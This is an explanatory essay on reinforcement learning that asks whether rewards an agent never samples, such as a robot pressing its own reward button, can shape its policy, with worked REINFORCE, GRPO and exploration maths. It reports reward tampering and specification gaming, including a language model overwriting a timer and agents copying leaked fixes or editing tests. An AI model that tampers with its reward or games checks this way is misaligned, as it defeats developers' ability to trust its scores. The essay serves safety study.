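# Why rewards a reinforcement learning agent never samples cannot shape its policy

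## The claim and the terms needed to state it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a reward, a number that rates how well it did. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that highly rated behaviour becomes more likely. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) recounts how researchers have used the method to train programs that beat champions at Go and poker and to control the plasma in fusion reactors, and how developers of large language models now use it to teach mathematics and coding.

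An agent that could reach the machinery that produces its reward could in principle set the reward itself. People who work on AI safety have long worried about this. One reply is that many such agents learn through on-policy reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent using only behaviour that the agent itself has produced. A reward the agent has never collected, however large, has therefore never reinforced any of its behaviour. This reply is correct, but it is easy to infer more from it than it supports.

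A person watches a cleaning robot and presses a button each time it drops trash into the can. Each press sends a reward of 1 to the training algorithm. The button is on a table within reach of the robot's arm. Could the robot learn to press it? The example follows one in Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), which argued against the assumption that reinforcement learning by its nature produces agents that pursue reward for its own sake. The essay made the point about rewards an agent never collects prominent in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Widely read posts on the forum LessWrong link to it, including an overview of alignment groups' work, a debate about what the success of language models implies, and several arguments over whether AI threatens human survival.

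### Acting, scoring, updating

The robot's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. With a wrapper on the floor ahead, the policy might give a probability of 70 percent to picking it up, almost 30 percent to driving past, and one in a million to turning round and pressing the button. An episode is one complete attempt at the task, here one cleaning of the room.

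*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) sets out the standard account, in which the agent's goal is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. This expected sum is an average over everything that could happen under the policy, so it includes button presses, weighted by their tiny probability. But nobody knows all the probabilities in a real room, so the training algorithm has to estimate the average from the episodes it has. The estimate omits anything that did not occur in those episodes.

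Training repeats a loop. The policy acts for a batch of episodes, and a person, a program or another model scores them. The algorithm then changes the network's weights slightly to make actions from the better episodes more probable and actions from the worse ones less probable. The changed policy produces the next batch. A sampled action is one the policy actually produced during training, not merely one it could have produced. Training is on-policy when every update uses only episodes from the current policy.

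The loop is much the same for language models, where researchers call an episode a rollout. In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models with 27 billion parameters to repair software, operate a terminal and do office work. The model made eight separate attempts at each task, and software tests or a grading model scored each attempt. The algorithm then subtracted the average score of the other attempts at the same task to get the attempt's advantage. The update makes a rollout's text more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Each update used 256 rollouts from 32 tasks, and the algorithm used no rollout twice.

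Large training runs of this sort are only approximately on-policy, because copies of a slightly older version of the model keep producing rollouts while the algorithm updates the weights. Zhang and colleagues sent the new weights to those copies at regular intervals (every second update for the stronger of their two starting models) and discarded rollouts from versions that were too old. The data therefore come from the model as it was a few steps earlier, but an action that no version has produced is still missing from them.

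Other methods learn from data that someone else produced. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines offline reinforcement learning as learning from previously collected data without gathering more. If the data includes another robot pressing the button and collecting the reward, training can strengthen button-pressing in a robot that has never tried it, so the claim about uncollected rewards, as stated, does not hold for offline learning.

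### Tampering and gaming

An exploit is any behaviour that earns reward without doing the intended task. The robot has at least two. It can press its own button, which is reward tampering. Reward tampering means raising the reward by interfering with the process that computes or delivers it. If the person gets careless and presses the button whenever the floor looks clean, the robot can also earn reward by pushing the trash under the rug. This is specification gaming, which means scoring well by an unintended solution while leaving the reward process alone.

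Many writers call both gaming and tampering "reward hacking", which has caused much confusion. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike and colleagues, 2018) separates them because designers can in principle cure gaming by writing a better reward function, whereas tampering bypasses or changes the function, however good it is. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) likewise restricts tampering to improper influence on the reward process and excludes gaming. One of its examples uses a real bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could use the bug to write itself a higher score.

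The line between gaming and tampering is not always sharp. Everitt and colleagues count any improper influence on the information the reward function receives as tampering, and putting a rug over the dirt is arguably such an influence. Commenters on Turner's later post, *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, disagreed about a similar case, in which a language model told to make a function run fast overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. One commenter thought this interfered with the reward itself. Another replied that the timer is an input to the reward function, like a camera. Under the narrower definition used for the robot, covering the dirt is gaming, because the robot touches neither the sensor nor anything behind it, and overwriting the timer is tampering.

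For the claim about uncollected rewards, the main difference between tampering and gaming is how often an untrained policy produces each. The probability that a policy produces a given behaviour before training rewards it is called propensity. An agent can encounter flaws in the specification in the ordinary course of the task, and Dharna and colleagues report that most experienced developers have come to expect exploitable loopholes in most reward functions. To press the button, by contrast, the robot has to leave the trash and go to an object that has no part in cleaning.

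Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a small simulation in which the exploit is the easiest behavior to find. A robot moves around a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty, and a sensor counts the cells that do not look dirty. At any step, the robot can cover the dirt in its cell with a rug. To actually clean, it must go to the dirt, vacuum it up, carry it to the bin, and drop it in. A robot that acts at random, as this one did at first, quickly discovers the rug but rarely completes the cleaning sequence. After 500 episodes, the trained robot covered two patches of dirt and delivered none to the bin.

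Sampling only partly explains that result. The sensor gave no extra reward for a delivery, so more chance deliveries would have done little to favour honest cleaning. The robot also learned from a store of old experience by estimating the value of each action, so it was not strictly an on-policy learner. But random behaviour does produce covered patches more often than deliveries, so Osei had to penalise use of the rug and fill half of every training batch with demonstrations of honest cleaning. The retrained robot delivered two of the four patches and covered none. In an earlier version, newer experience had overwritten the demonstrations, and the robot had slid back towards its old performance.

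Zhang and colleagues encountered gaming that they had not built into their environments. Some of their coding tasks included the project's version history, and in one of these the model found the published fix there and applied it. In another environment, it copied a finished implementation from a build folder. These exploits appeared in training rollouts, where the algorithm could reward them, so the researchers deleted the leaked material. They also isolated the test files and restored them before scoring, so that an agent would gain nothing by editing them. This guards against tampering, which can be within reach of a coding agent because the files it works with may include the one that decides its reward.

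There are only opinions so far about how likely an agent is to reach the deeper forms, such as overwriting the reward value inside the training system. In the discussion under Turner's later post, two commenters disagreed about this, and neither offered measurements. One thought it would be very hard for a model in a professional training system to stumble into overwriting its reward, even if nobody had tried to prevent it. The other thought it quite plausible that a model would.

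### Three claims

The first and weakest claim, the *update claim*, is that the reward of an action the policy did not sample does not enter the update. Suppose the robot cleans for a hundred episodes and never touches the button. The algorithm then has a hundred records of the robot driving, picking things up and dropping them, with the rewards that followed. None of them contains the reward for pressing the button, so the algorithm computes the same change to the weights whether that reward is zero or a million.

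Good behaviour goes unrewarded for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues prepared 3,096 tasks that asked for a new software feature, and on 2,559 of them, about 83 percent, their model failed in all eight of its first attempts. A correct solution would have earned reward on any of those tasks. But when all eight scores are zero, no attempt is better than the average of the others, so every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update.

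The *training-run claim* is that if the policy never samples a behaviour during training, that behaviour's own reward never reinforces it. This follows from applying the update claim to each batch in turn. Imagine two runs that are identical, including their random draws, except that the reward for a press is zero in one and a million in the other. Both start with the same policy. If the first batch contains no press, both runs produce the same episodes with the same rewards and make the same update, so their policies are still identical when the second batch begins. If no later batch contains a press either, the same reasoning applies to each, and the two runs end with identical policies.

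The derivation is sound, but its condition is much harder to meet than the condition for a single update. Of the feature-writing tasks that the model had failed eight times, ordinary sampling produced solutions to 33 within 25 updates. An exploit can turn up late in the same way. Zhang and colleagues chart 200 updates for their stronger model, which used 51,200 rollouts. If each rollout has an independent one-in-a-million chance of containing some exploit, the chance that it appears at least once is about 5 percent. At one in ten thousand, the chance is above 99 percent. Whether an exploit appears therefore depends heavily on the starting policy. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the same dependence for useful behaviour: the starting model limits what reinforcement learning can explore, and reward helps only where that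 model already reaches high-scoring answers.

The training-run claim also allows the probability of a press to change during training. One network computes the probabilities of all the robot's actions, so training on some actions shifts the probabilities of others. After training, the two identical robots are equally likely to press the button, but both may be more likely to press it than they were at the start.

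The *safety claim* is that an agent that never tampered in training will therefore not tamper later. It does not follow from the other two claims without further assumptions.

One assumption is that the agent never samples the reward. A policy with a one-in-a-million chance of pressing the button in any given episode would usually go 51,200 episodes without pressing it, but a fleet of robots running that policy would press it about ten times in ten million episodes of use. If training continues after release, as some of Turner's commenters expect for future systems, each press can earn reward and make further presses more likely.

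The safety claim also requires that no behaviour rewarded in training generalises to tampering. A network generalises when it applies what it has learned to new situations. Suppose training rewarded the robot for switching off lights as it left a room. The button on the table resembles a light switch, so the robot may press it the first time it passes close by, even though it has never pressed it before.

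A planning agent chooses actions by predicting their consequences with a model of the world. If the model predicts that pressing the button brings reward, and the agent picks whatever it expects to bring the most reward, it can press the button at the first opportunity. Everitt and colleagues have such agents in mind. They use "RL agent" for anything that optimises a reward signal, and they conclude that such agents will often have tampering as an instrumental goal, meaning a goal that serves as a means to something else. Turner was writing about policies shaped by past updates, so the two can seem to disagree when they are discussing different kinds of agent. The update claim also holds for a planning robot that trains on-policy, but it covers only what happens after an action, and the robot's first press needs no reinforcement.

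## What a policy-gradient update credits and what it leaves out

Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy's weights in the direction that raises expected reward. That direction depends on the reward of every available action, including actions the agent has never taken. But the algorithm can only estimate the direction from sampled episodes, so rewards the agent never samples cannot affect the update.

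### The exact gradient

Suppose the cleaning robot faces a bandit problem, in which each episode has one choice and one reward. The robot works with probability 0.899, idles with probability 0.100, and tampers, by pressing its button, with probability 0.001. Working earns a reward of 1, idling earns 0, and tampering earns 10. The mean reward is 0.899 × 1 + 0.100 × 0 + 0.001 × 10 = 0.909.

The policy holds one adjustable number for each action, the action's logit, written h. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the sum of them all:

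π(k) = exp h(k) / Σⱼ exp h(j)

Because the probabilities share a denominator, raising one logit makes its action more probable and every other action less probable. If h(k) rises slightly, π(k) grows at the rate π(k) × (1 − π(k)), and the probability of any other action j shrinks at the rate π(j) × π(k). Multiplying these rates by the actions' rewards and adding them up gives the effect on the mean reward, r̄:

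gradient on h(k) = π(k) × (r(k) − r̄)

So a logit should rise if its action gets more reward than average, and the size of its gradient is proportional to how often the policy takes that action. For the robot, the gradient is 0.0818 on the working logit, −0.0909 on the idling logit, and 0.001 × (10 − 0.909), or about 0.0091, on the tampering logit.

The reward for tampering affects all three numbers because it is part of the mean. If that reward were 1,000 instead of 10, the mean would be 1.899. The reward for working would then be below the mean, and the gradient on the logit for working would be −0.808. An algorithm that followed the exact gradient would therefore respond to the button from its first update, even if the robot had never touched it.

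### One sampled episode

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave a family of rules that get by with the one reward the agent received. The policy picks an action A and receives a reward R. In the robot's case, the algorithm then changes every logit by

Δh(k) = η × (R − b) × (1[k = A] − π(k))

The step size η sets how far one update moves the policy. The baseline b is a reference level for the reward, so R − b is the advantage. The term 1[k = A] equals 1 for the action the policy picked and 0 for the others. Williams named these rules REINFORCE.

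The rule is right on average. Each action a comes up with probability π(a), and averaging the update over all the actions that might have come up gives η × π(k) × (r(k) − r̄), which is the exact gradient times the step size. The baseline cancels out. Williams proved the corresponding result for whole networks. Here are the updates for the robot, in units of the step size, with a baseline of 0.909:

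| Sampled action | Working logit | Idling logit | Tampering logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work (reward 1) | +0.0092 | −0.0091 | −0.00009 |
| Idle (reward 0) | +0.817 | −0.818 | +0.0009 |
| Tamper (reward 10) | −8.17 | −0.91 | +9.08 |
| Average, weighted by probability | +0.0818 | −0.0909 | +0.0091 |

The bottom row matches the exact gradient, but no single episode's update does. One episode with tampering raises the tampering logit by 9.08 times the step size, about a thousand times the average change. With a step size of 0.1, that makes tampering five times as likely. With a step size of 1, it raises the probability of tampering from 0.1% to more than 99%. The other 999 episodes in a thousand barely change the logit. The exact gradient would raise the logit a little in every episode, whereas sampled training concentrates the same increase in the rare episodes with tampering. A run that never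 samples tampering therefore gets almost none of that increase.

In *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023) write the version of the rule that has no baseline in a form that makes the omission easy to see. They use the formula for the exact gradient but replace the true list of rewards with an estimated one, which contains the sampled action's reward divided by that action's probability, and zero for every other action. The robot's true list is 1, 0, 10. After an episode of work the estimated list is 1.11, 0, 0, and after an episode of tampering it is 0, 0, 10,000. The estimated lists average to the true one only because the 10,000 appears about once in a thousand episodes.

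The missing reward could still affect the update through the baseline. The mean of 0.909 includes the 0.01 that tampering adds, and nobody could calculate that mean from the records of a robot that had never pressed the button. An earlier proof relied on a baseline that Mei and colleagues call unrealistic. In practice, b comes from rewards the agent has already received. Williams described a running average that gives more weight to recent rewards, and lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh use the plain average of all rewards so far. For a robot that has not tampered, either average would stay near 0.90.

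The claim about the update depends on estimating the baseline from sampled rewards. If the baseline were instead the true mean, and tampering gave a reward of 1,000, every episode of work would score below the baseline. Training would then discourage work, even though the robot had never gone near the button.

Most real episodes contain many actions and often only a single reward at the end. Williams's version for such episodes applies the final reward to every step, so the update strengthens every action in a highly rewarded episode, including actions that had nothing to do with the reward. If the robot drops a wrapper, turns round and knocks the button with its arm, the update strengthens all three actions.

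Over many episodes, the irrelevant steps gain no lasting advantage. In *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) worked out which steps do, using a simplified language model that learns only from its successful attempts. On average, the update favours a step if attempts that include it succeed more often than attempts that don't. They found that learning can take exponentially long when partly correct sequences don't make success more likely.

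The same applies to an exploit with several steps. The robot gets no reward for driving to the table unless it then presses the button. If pressing the button takes three consecutive steps, and the robot takes each with probability 1/10, only one episode in a thousand reaches the reward. Until one does, that reward cannot make any of the three steps more likely.

### How long an action can stay unsampled

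If the policy takes an action with probability p in each episode, the chance that it never takes that action in N independent episodes is (1 − p)ᴺ. For the robot, p is 0.001, so the chance of no tampering is 37 percent over 1,000 episodes and 0.7 percent over 5,000. Two robots that start with the same policy and train in the same way could therefore behave quite differently after 1,000 episodes because only one of them happened to press the button.

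The same calculation can also put an upper limit on p when an event has never been observed. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) needed such a limit to interpret long series of failures in *The Invisible Leash?*, which compares the problems that language models could solve before and after reinforcement learning. If N samples contain no occurrence, the upper limit on p at 95 percent confidence is 1 minus the Nth root of 0.05, which is very close to 3/N. For 8,192 failed attempts at a problem, the limit is about 0.00037, or one in 2,700. For 1,000 episodes without tampering, it is 0.3 percent, three times the robot's actual rate.

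Both formulas assume that p stays fixed, but training changes it. When p varies, the chance of no tampering is the product of each episode's chance of no tampering, and 3/N bounds the average of p over the run. The robot's later behaviour depends on p at the end of the run, which can be higher than the average.

A softmax never gives any action a probability of exactly zero, because the exponential of a finite number is always positive. Williams noted this for the two-action case. Wu and colleagues make the same point about language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the logits are finite and no rule excludes a token, every text the model is allowed to write has a nonzero probability. "Never sampled" therefore means not sampled in a finite number of episodes. Mei and colleagues proved that REINFORCE on a bandit would sample every action infinitely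 often if it ran forever.

An action can have a probability of exactly zero if something other than the softmax sets it to zero. Some sampling procedures cut off the least probable tokens, so the model cannot produce them while the cut-off applies. An exercise in the Edinburgh slides covers the extreme case, where a policy starts out giving one action a probability of 1. The factor 1[k = A] − π(k) is then zero for every action, so REINFORCE never changes the policy, whatever the rewards are.

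### Groups of rollouts

A common way to train language models is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Like the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues, it compares several rollouts for the same prompt, here G of them. The advantage of each is

A(i) = (r(i) − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every reward in the formula comes from one of the G rollouts. The baseline is the group's mean reward, so it comes from sampled rewards too.

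When all the rollouts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero. This happened on the feature-writing tasks that Zhang and colleagues' model failed eight times. In *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice*, Tang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had the model retry such problems with its earlier wrong answers listed in the prompt as mistakes to avoid, then replaced failures in the group with any correct solutions it produced.

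If one rollout in a group of G earns 1 and the rest earn 0, the mean reward is 1/G and the standard deviation is √(G − 1)/G. The successful rollout has an advantage of √(G − 1), and each failure has −1/√(G − 1). In a group of eight, these advantages are 2.65 and −0.38. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives the general formula for any share of successes.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which removes their scale. If seven rollouts get a reward of 1 for honest work and the eighth gets 10 by tampering, the eighth has an advantage of 2.65, and it would have the same advantage if its reward were a million. Under REINFORCE, the update grows in proportion to the reward. So under GRPO, how often a model samples an exploit can matter much more than the size of the exploit's reward. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) computes advantages from a softmax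 of the rewards, which also gives no update when all rewards are equal, but an exceptionally high score in a group of eight can get an advantage close to 7.

A tampering episode also changes the advantages of the other episodes in its group. In a group with seven episodes of work and one of idling, the mean reward is 0.875 and working has an advantage of 0.38. If tampering replaces one of the episodes of work, the mean rises to 2 and the advantage of working falls to −0.33, so the update discourages working.

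Most groups will contain no tampering at all. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculated how often an update goes ahead without some rare behaviour. Suppose that a share μ of the model's attempts earn the reward, and that a smaller share τ earn it in one particular rare way. The chance that a group contains both successes and failures, but no example of the rare way, is

(1 − τ)ᴳ − (μ − τ)ᴳ − (1 − μ)ᴳ

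Plyusov and colleagues studied rare correct solutions, but the same algebra applies to a rare exploit that scores as well as a correct answer. With μ at 0.5 and τ at 0.001, the chance that a group produces an update without including the exploit is 50 percent for groups of 2, 98 percent for groups of 8 and 36 percent for groups of 1,024. In groups of 2, both rollouts often earn the same reward, so there is no update. Groups of 1,024 usually include the exploit. Several of these researchers used groups of 8, where almost every update happens without it.

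### Probability that moves without a sample

The probability of tampering can change even if the robot never tampers. Under REINFORCE, the logit of an action k that the policy did not pick changes by −η × (R − b) × π(k), which is tiny when the action is rare. The larger effect comes from the shared softmax denominator. After an episode of idling with a step size of 0.1, the tampering logit rises very slightly, but the working logit rises about 900 times as much. Working therefore becomes more likely and both other actions become less likely, with tampering falling from 0.1 percent to about 0.094 percent.

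Suppose the robot works but the person forgets to reward it, so the episode earns 0. Working, by far the most probable action, has scored below the baseline, so it loses probability to the other two actions. The probability of tampering rises to about 0.1007 percent. If the person keeps forgetting, further episodes of work keep raising that probability, but by less and less as the baseline falls towards zero.

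In *Beyond the Sampled Token*, Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025) describe the same mechanism for a language model choosing its next token. Penalising a token raises the logits of the others in proportion to their probabilities, so the most probable token gains the most unless it is the one penalised. They tracked the probabilities of the top-ranked tokens while training two language models. Under GRPO, the top-ranked token gained probability at the expense of the alternatives. Training on failures alone slowed this trend but did not stop it. They also built a small problem in which six three-step sequences earned the same reward, and the policy trained with GRPO ended up producing only one of them.

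Under GRPO, the logit of an unsampled response does not move at all if the logits are independent of one another. Yu and colleagues prove this with a formula for the change in the logit of any response:

Δh(k) = η × (A(k) if the group contains k, otherwise 0) − η × C × π(k)

C is the sum of the group's advantages, and GRPO's normalisation makes it zero. The probability of an unsampled response can still change through the denominator. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that correct solutions too rare to be sampled lose probability as the sampled ones gain. This usually happens when training goes well. In the group with seven rewarded episodes of work and one of idling, an update with a step size of 0.1 lowers the probability of tampering by 2.6 percent of its value. If the work episodes had earned 0 and the idling episode 1, the same update would have raised it by 2.7 percent.

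These losses can add up. Plyusov and colleagues simulated a softmax policy with 128,000 actions, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of the correct actions grew at every group size. But at intermediate sizes, the gains went to a small subset of them, and those that became less likely had started with most of the correct actions' total probability. Groups of 131,072 samples largely avoided this. If sampling too few actions can lower the probability of correct actions that would have earned full reward, it can do the same to an unsampled exploit. Successful training on the intended task therefore gives some protection against exploits, even though its updates contain no information about them.

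Yu and colleagues reversed the effect by dividing the advantages of successful rollouts by ten. This makes C negative, which raises the logit of every unsampled response in proportion to its probability. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model trained this way solved 92.8 percent of the problems on a test within 16 attempts, compared with 90.3 percent for ordinary GRPO. The result fits the theory, although they did not measure the probabilities of unsampled responses directly. The change also made training unstable, and one run collapsed after about 78 steps. By the formula, the change raises the logits of unsampled exploits as well as unsampled correct answers.

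The full version of GRPO adds clipping and a penalty. Clipping stops the update from pushing a rollout's probability further once it has changed by a set fraction, which can leave C different from zero. The penalty pulls the policy back towards a reference model, often a copy of the model from before training. If training has made an exploit rarer than in the reference model, the penalty makes it more common again. Yu and colleagues extended their formula to cover both parts, and neither uses the reward of a response outside the group.

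### Shared weights

In a neural network the logits are not independent, because they all come from the same weights. For a small update, Yu and colleagues give the approximate change in the log-probability of an unsampled behaviour u:

Δ log π(u) ≈ η × Σᵢ A(i) × K(u, i)

The alignment K(u, i) measures how far the weight changes that make rollout i more probable also make u more probable. It is positive if the two behaviours depend on the weights in similar ways, near zero if they are unrelated, and negative if strengthening one weakens the other. (Formally, it is the inner product of the gradients of their log-probabilities.)

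In the earlier example of a robot that earns reward for switching off lights, suppose one rollout in a group of eight switches them off and gets an advantage of 2.65. If that rollout's alignment with pressing the button is 0.5 and the other seven have an alignment of zero, an update with a step size of 0.1 adds 0.13 to the log-probability of pressing the button, which makes a press 14 percent more likely. Twenty such updates would raise the probability of a press from 0.1 percent to 1.4 percent, even if the robot never pressed the button during them. The chance of getting through the next 1,000 episodes without a press would fall from 37 percent to less than one in a million.

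Yu and colleagues argue that such changes average out. Because GRPO's advantages sum to zero, any alignment u shares equally with every rollout in the group cancels. If the remaining differences in alignment are uncorrelated with the advantages, the expected change is zero. That assumption seems fair for an arbitrary unseen answer to a mathematics problem but is much less safe for tampering. If the highest-scoring rollouts most resemble tampering, as the light-switching rollout does here, the correlation is positive and each update makes tampering more likely.

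The reward for u does not appear in the formula, however strong the alignment. Two robots that differ only in the reward for pressing a button, zero for the first and a million for the second, therefore diverge only at the first press. With REINFORCE and a baseline near 0.9, that press makes the first robot less likely to press again, because zero is below the baseline. The second robot's tampering logit rises by about a million times the step size.

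## How exploration schemes bring untried actions into training

An agent that keeps repeating what has worked may never find anything better. Designers often add an exploration scheme, which is a rule or an extra reward that makes the agent try actions it would otherwise take rarely or never. Training can only reinforce tampering that the agent has sampled, so any such scheme weakens the protection, though some weaken it far more than others. Under one common scheme, an agent completes a five-step route to the button about 6 times in 10 billion attempts. Under others, the agent deliberately heads down the same route.

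### Why optimality requires trying everything

Many theorems about reinforcement learning guarantee that an algorithm will eventually find the best policy. Suppose two training runs differ only in the reward for pressing the button, which is 0 in one and 10 in the other. The robot should work in the first run and press the button in the second, but if it never presses the button, both runs end with the same policy. An algorithm guaranteed to find the best policy in either case must therefore press the button at some point. If rewards vary at random, a few presses can mislead it, so it has to keep pressing the button occasionally for as long as it runs.

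The condition is explicit in tabular value learning, where the agent keeps a table with an estimated value Q(s, a) for every action a in every situation s. After each step, the best-known method, Q-learning, changes one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, α is the step size and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. The table converges to the true values if the agent takes every action in every situation infinitely often and the step sizes shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite. If the robot never presses the button, the entry for pressing keeps its initial value.

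Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, points out that an agent cannot feasibly visit every situation many times when there are very many of them, as in a video game whose screen has millions of pixels. Few practical agents therefore meet this condition. But an agent that does meet it will find the tampering if tampering yields the most reward.

### What policy gradients find without help

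Plain policy-gradient methods have no separate exploration rule. They explore only because the softmax gives every action some probability, so whether a neglected action gets tried depends on how fast its probability falls. The robot has a chance of never tampering only if its probabilities of tampering in each episode add up to a finite number over an endless run of episodes.

Suppose p, the robot's chance of tampering in an episode, starts at 0.1 and halves with each episode. The probabilities add up to 0.2, and the robot has an 81 percent chance of never tampering, however long it runs. If p instead falls as 0.1/t, where t is the episode number, the sum grows without limit and the robot will tamper eventually, but it may take a very long time. The chance of no tampering is still just under a quarter after a million episodes and about 6 percent after a trillion.

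Mei and colleagues proved in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* that REINFORCE belongs to the slower case. On a bandit, it cannot make an action's probability fall faster than in proportion to 1/t, and with a small enough constant step size the policy converges to the best action. *Small steps no more* (2025), by several of the same researchers, extended the result to any constant step size. Both proofs assume that no two actions have the same average reward. The robot in the bandit example, where tampering earns 10 and working earns 1, will therefore end up pressing the button in almost every episode.

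An agent that is guaranteed to converge eventually can still stay on a worse action for longer than anyone will train it. Mei and colleagues constructed a bandit on which the policy makes almost no progress for a time inversely proportional to the best action's initial probability, so lowering that probability from one in a thousand to one in a million makes the delay a thousand times as long. *Small steps no more* simulated a bandit with four actions, using ten runs of a million steps at each step size. With step sizes of 1 and 10, every run quickly found the best action. With a step size of 100, one run was still far from it at the end, and with 1,000, three were.

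Some faster methods can miss the best action forever. Natural policy gradient, the prototype for the widely used algorithms TRPO and PPO, in effect divides each update by the probability of the sampled action. Its updates therefore don't shrink as one action comes to dominate, as REINFORCE's do, so the probabilities of the other actions can fall exponentially. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) tested the method on two actions with rewards of 1 and 0. The baseline was −1, so even the worthless action scored above it and became more likely each time the agent took it. At three increasing step sizes, 5, 14 and 22 percent of 100 runs settled on the worthless action.

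Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) proved in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* that this trade-off is general, at least when rewards contain no noise. Without outside information about which action is best, any method that converges faster than 1/t has some chance of settling on a worse action. If tampering is the highest-reward action, this failure prevents the agent from settling on it.

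Researchers have found ways to restore the guarantee that the agent finds the best action, but each removes the accidental protection that comes from never sampling some actions. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) uses the policy's true mean reward as the baseline, which a real training run could not calculate. Chung and colleagues have the agent draw its actions from a second, more random policy and correct the updates for the difference. Natural policy gradient then finds the best action as long as the second policy gives every action a minimum probability that falls more slowly than 1/√t, where t is the training step.

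The size of the reward for tampering also matters. In *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, Lattimore (2026) studied a continuous-time approximation of policy gradient on a bandit with two good actions, one slightly better, and many bad ones. As the bad actions lose probability, the two good ones gain it, but unless the step size is very small, one of them ends up with almost all of it, and which one is largely due to chance. To prevent this, the step size has to be on the order of the squared difference between their rewards, which is around 0.0025 if tampering earns 1 and honest work 0.95. With larger steps, a robot that starts out equally likely to do either could settle on tampering, or on honest work for a very long time.

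All these proofs concern bandits in which each action has its own logit. For tasks with several steps, Chung and colleagues offered only simulations. Their agent started in one corner room of a four-room grid. The two adjacent rooms held goals with rewards of 0.6 and 0.3, and the farthest room held a goal with a reward of 1. With low baselines, the policy lost its randomness early and tended to get stuck, in one case without reaching any goal in time. Agents with high baselines earned more reward. An agent whose policy loses its randomness early can likewise miss a high-reward tampering route that begins beyond an easier honest reward.

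### Random actions

Under epsilon-greedy exploration, the agent takes the action it currently rates best, except on a small fraction ε of steps, when it draws one of its |A| actions at random. An action that it does not rate best therefore has a probability of ε/|A| at each step. If a tampering route consists of k particular steps in a row, none of which the agent would otherwise take, its probability from a given starting point is

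(ε/|A|)ᵏ

With ε at 0.1 and seven actions, the chances are as follows:

| Steps in the route | Chance per attempt | Chance of at least one success in a million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 70 | almost 100% |
| 2 | 1 in 4,900 | almost 100% |
| 3 | 1 in 343,000 | 95% |
| 4 | 1 in 24 million | 4% |
| 5 | 1 in 1.7 billion | 0.06% |

If the button stays within reach for a whole episode of 100 steps, the robot has a 76 percent chance of pressing it in that episode. The chance of reaching the button through exploration depends on how many of the steps there the robot would not take anyway. If trash often lies beside the table, a five-step route from the door may need only one random step.

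The first success also makes the next one easier. Suppose a robot that uses Q-learning presses the button once and collects 10. The table entry for pressing from that spot rises, so the robot will soon press deliberately whenever it gets there and will need one fewer random step to collect the reward. Q-learning updates then pass the higher value back to the previous spot on the route, then to the one before that, and so on.

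Designers usually reduce ε during training. If they set it to 1/t at step t, the robot still tries a one-step route eventually, because the sum of 1/(7t) grows without bound. For a two-step route, the chances add up to only 1/49, so a robot that trains forever has at most about a 2 percent chance of completing it. Exploration at this rate may also never discover something that is visible only at exponentially growing intervals, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) note in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*.

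### Entropy bonuses and temperature

A policy's entropy, H = −Σ π(a) × ln π(a), measures how evenly it spreads probability over the actions. An entropy bonus adds τ × H to the objective the algorithm maximises, where the weight τ sets how strongly the objective favours randomness. On a bandit, the best policy under this objective makes π(a) proportional to exp(r(a)/τ). An action whose reward is Δ below the best action's therefore keeps exp(−Δ/τ) times the best action's probability.

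Suppose someone has unplugged the button, so pressing it earns nothing, while working earns 1. With τ at 0.1, the robot still presses the button about once in 22,000 episodes. Over 51,200 episodes, the number of rollouts Zhang and colleagues used for their stronger model, it would have a 90 percent chance of pressing at least once. If someone plugged the button back in, a press could earn the reward of 10. Halving τ to 0.05 lowers the rate to about one press in 485 million episodes.

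The bonus also reaches actions the robot has never sampled. It changes the logit of action k in proportion to

τ × π(k) × (−ln π(k) − H)

This is positive for any sufficiently rare action. The formula uses only probabilities, which the algorithm can get from the policy without trying any action. The update still doesn't include the reward for pressing the button, but the bonus makes the robot more likely to collect that reward. Chung and colleagues observe that an entropy bonus keeps a policy from settling completely on a bad action, but also on the best one.

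For routes of several steps, some versions of the bonus also count the randomness of later steps. If actions have predictable results, the best policy then gives each complete path a probability proportional to exp(total reward/τ). A detour's probability therefore depends on how much reward the agent gives up by taking it, not on its length alone. When τ is 0.1, a five-step detour that earns 0.2 less reward than a given honest path is about 14 percent as likely. But very many other detours may earn the same reward, so the robot could wander for a long time before finding this one.

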